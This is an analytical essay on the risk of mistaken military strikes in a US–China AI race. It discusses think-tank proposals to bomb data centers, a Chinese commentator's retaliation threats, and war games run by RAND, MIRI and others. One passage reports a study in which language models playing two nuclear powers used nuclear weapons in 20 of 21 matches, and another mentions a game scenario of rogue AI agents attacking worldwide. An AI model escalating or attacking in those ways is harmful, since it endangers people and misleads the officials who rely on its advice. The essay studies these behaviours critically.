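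Tracking inputs such as chips, computing power and data centers is worth doing, but Arnold warns that a government that watches little else can be misled. Measurements of performance would be better evidence, as long as the rival doesn't withhold its best model.

Stokes went further at an online event on September 3. He said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on data centers, according to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on 华侨网, a news site for overseas Chinese. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, replied that attacking data centers because of how China might use them later would be extremely reckless.

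Settling the standard of evidence in advance is a good idea, because officials who wait until a crisis can lower it to fit whatever evidence they have. But a list of only the facts that would justify an attack is one-sided, as Team B's assignment was in 1976. The agencies should also write down what evidence would show that a project is harmless, and what they would expect to see within a month if it is harmless and if it is not.

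The strongest Chinese reaction came from Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026), he wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war. He said it should respond by hitting American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and targets on the American mainland, using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, and said such firmness would make war less likely.

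Hu wrote as a private citizen and noted that officials don't discuss such scenarios in public. His threat would still give an American leader reason to expect heavy retaliation and so raise the threshold for a strike. But his chosen method would be very dangerous because American satellites would detect an intercontinental missile without being able to identify its warhead. Officers would have less than half an hour to decide whether a nuclear attack had begun.

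Hu also thought it wrong to dismiss Stokes's views as one man's fantasy, because American experts move between think tanks and government. 华侨网 was more careful, noting that a think tank's report is not government policy. Beijing would make its own intelligence error if it mistook the report for a US government plan. A private explanation from Washington could help prevent that, as could the talks on military AI that Stokes and a colleague recommend in an article listed in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026).

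### Games about an AI crisis

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for officials, company leaders and academics. In its "Day After" games, people play the president's senior national security advisers and recommend a response to a development in AI.

In the game Two Moonshots, intelligence agencies report that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support. RAND found that the players' recommendations depended on what they already believed. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an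 understanding with China.

A required review may not prevent a mistaken strike, because the people most likely to order such a strike are those who think there is no time to lose, and they would also want to skip the review.

The war game Robot Insurgency began with a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Players gave advice before and after learning who was responsible. RAND reports that identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, because it would shape the international response.

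Abecassis describes tabletop exercises about an AI race, including one built on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superintelligence. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other in secret. Both projects continued more slowly, and he never saw spying, cyberattacks or even bombing stop AI development. He acknowledges that his sample is small.

*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes a war game in which leading language models ran two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Some matches had a deadline and others were open-ended. According to HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study*, time pressure changed how the models behaved, but at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 matches. Payne also found that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

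| Game | Players | Runs | Delay or request for clarification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots (RAND) | People as presidential advisers | 6 | The published takeaways mention neither | Split between countering China and seeking an understanding |
| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | People as presidential advisers | 4 | Players wanted to know who was responsible | Advice given before and after they learned the answer |
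| AI race exercises (MIRI) | People as the US and China | Small number, not stated | Not reported | Covert sabotage by both sides, slower progress |
| Nuclear crises (Payne) | Language models as two nuclear powers | 21 | No model gave way completely | Nuclear use in 20 matches |

### What a game can show about real leaders

Girven, who works on the RAND games, says their goal is preparedness rather than prediction. The games are good at revealing gaps. For example, if six groups of experienced people all need to know whether a technical claim is true and nobody in the room can tell them, the government learns that it needs to find an expert who can before a crisis.

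Games are much worse at showing how often a real leader would wait. Players have an afternoon, so they can't ask for another month of satellite images, and they know that nobody will die if they are wrong. Chance can also strongly affect the results when there are only a few runs. If similar groups would ask the rival for clarification 39 percent of the time, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that no group asked in six runs.

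The results from language models are a poor guide to how human leaders would act. Leaders have been through many nuclear crises since 1945, and none has used a nuclear weapon during one. The matches show how the models behave, which matters if an official asks one for advice in a crisis. They might also matter if agencies use AI to imitate a rival in a red cell. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) examines whether an AI system can do this in a game about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. If an AI adversary escalated much more readily than a real government, its human opponents would learn to strike early.

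Even an accurate war game may not change a decision. In 1964 senior officials took part in two Pentagon war games about Vietnam, called Sigma. The games suggested that bombing North Vietnam wouldn't break its will to fight. The United States still began its main bombing campaign in March 1965.

The AI games are also flawed because they start from a real breakthrough by the rival, so players can't strike a harmless project by mistake. They can only learn what they lose by hesitating. The exercise that CNAS recommends would have the same flaw if it tested only when and how to intervene.

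A better exercise would make the rival's project harmless in half the runs and dangerous in the other half, give players the same ambiguous first reports, and not tell them which version they were playing. Randomly chosen groups would have a red cell, a required delay, or a direct line to a team playing the rival. The organizers could then count mistaken strikes and missed threats with and without each safeguard. If a safeguard cut mistaken strikes from half of the harmless cases to a quarter, they would need about 55 harmless runs with the safeguard and 55 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need a similar number of dangerous runs to check that it didn't cause too many missed threats, and RAND has already run more games than this would require.
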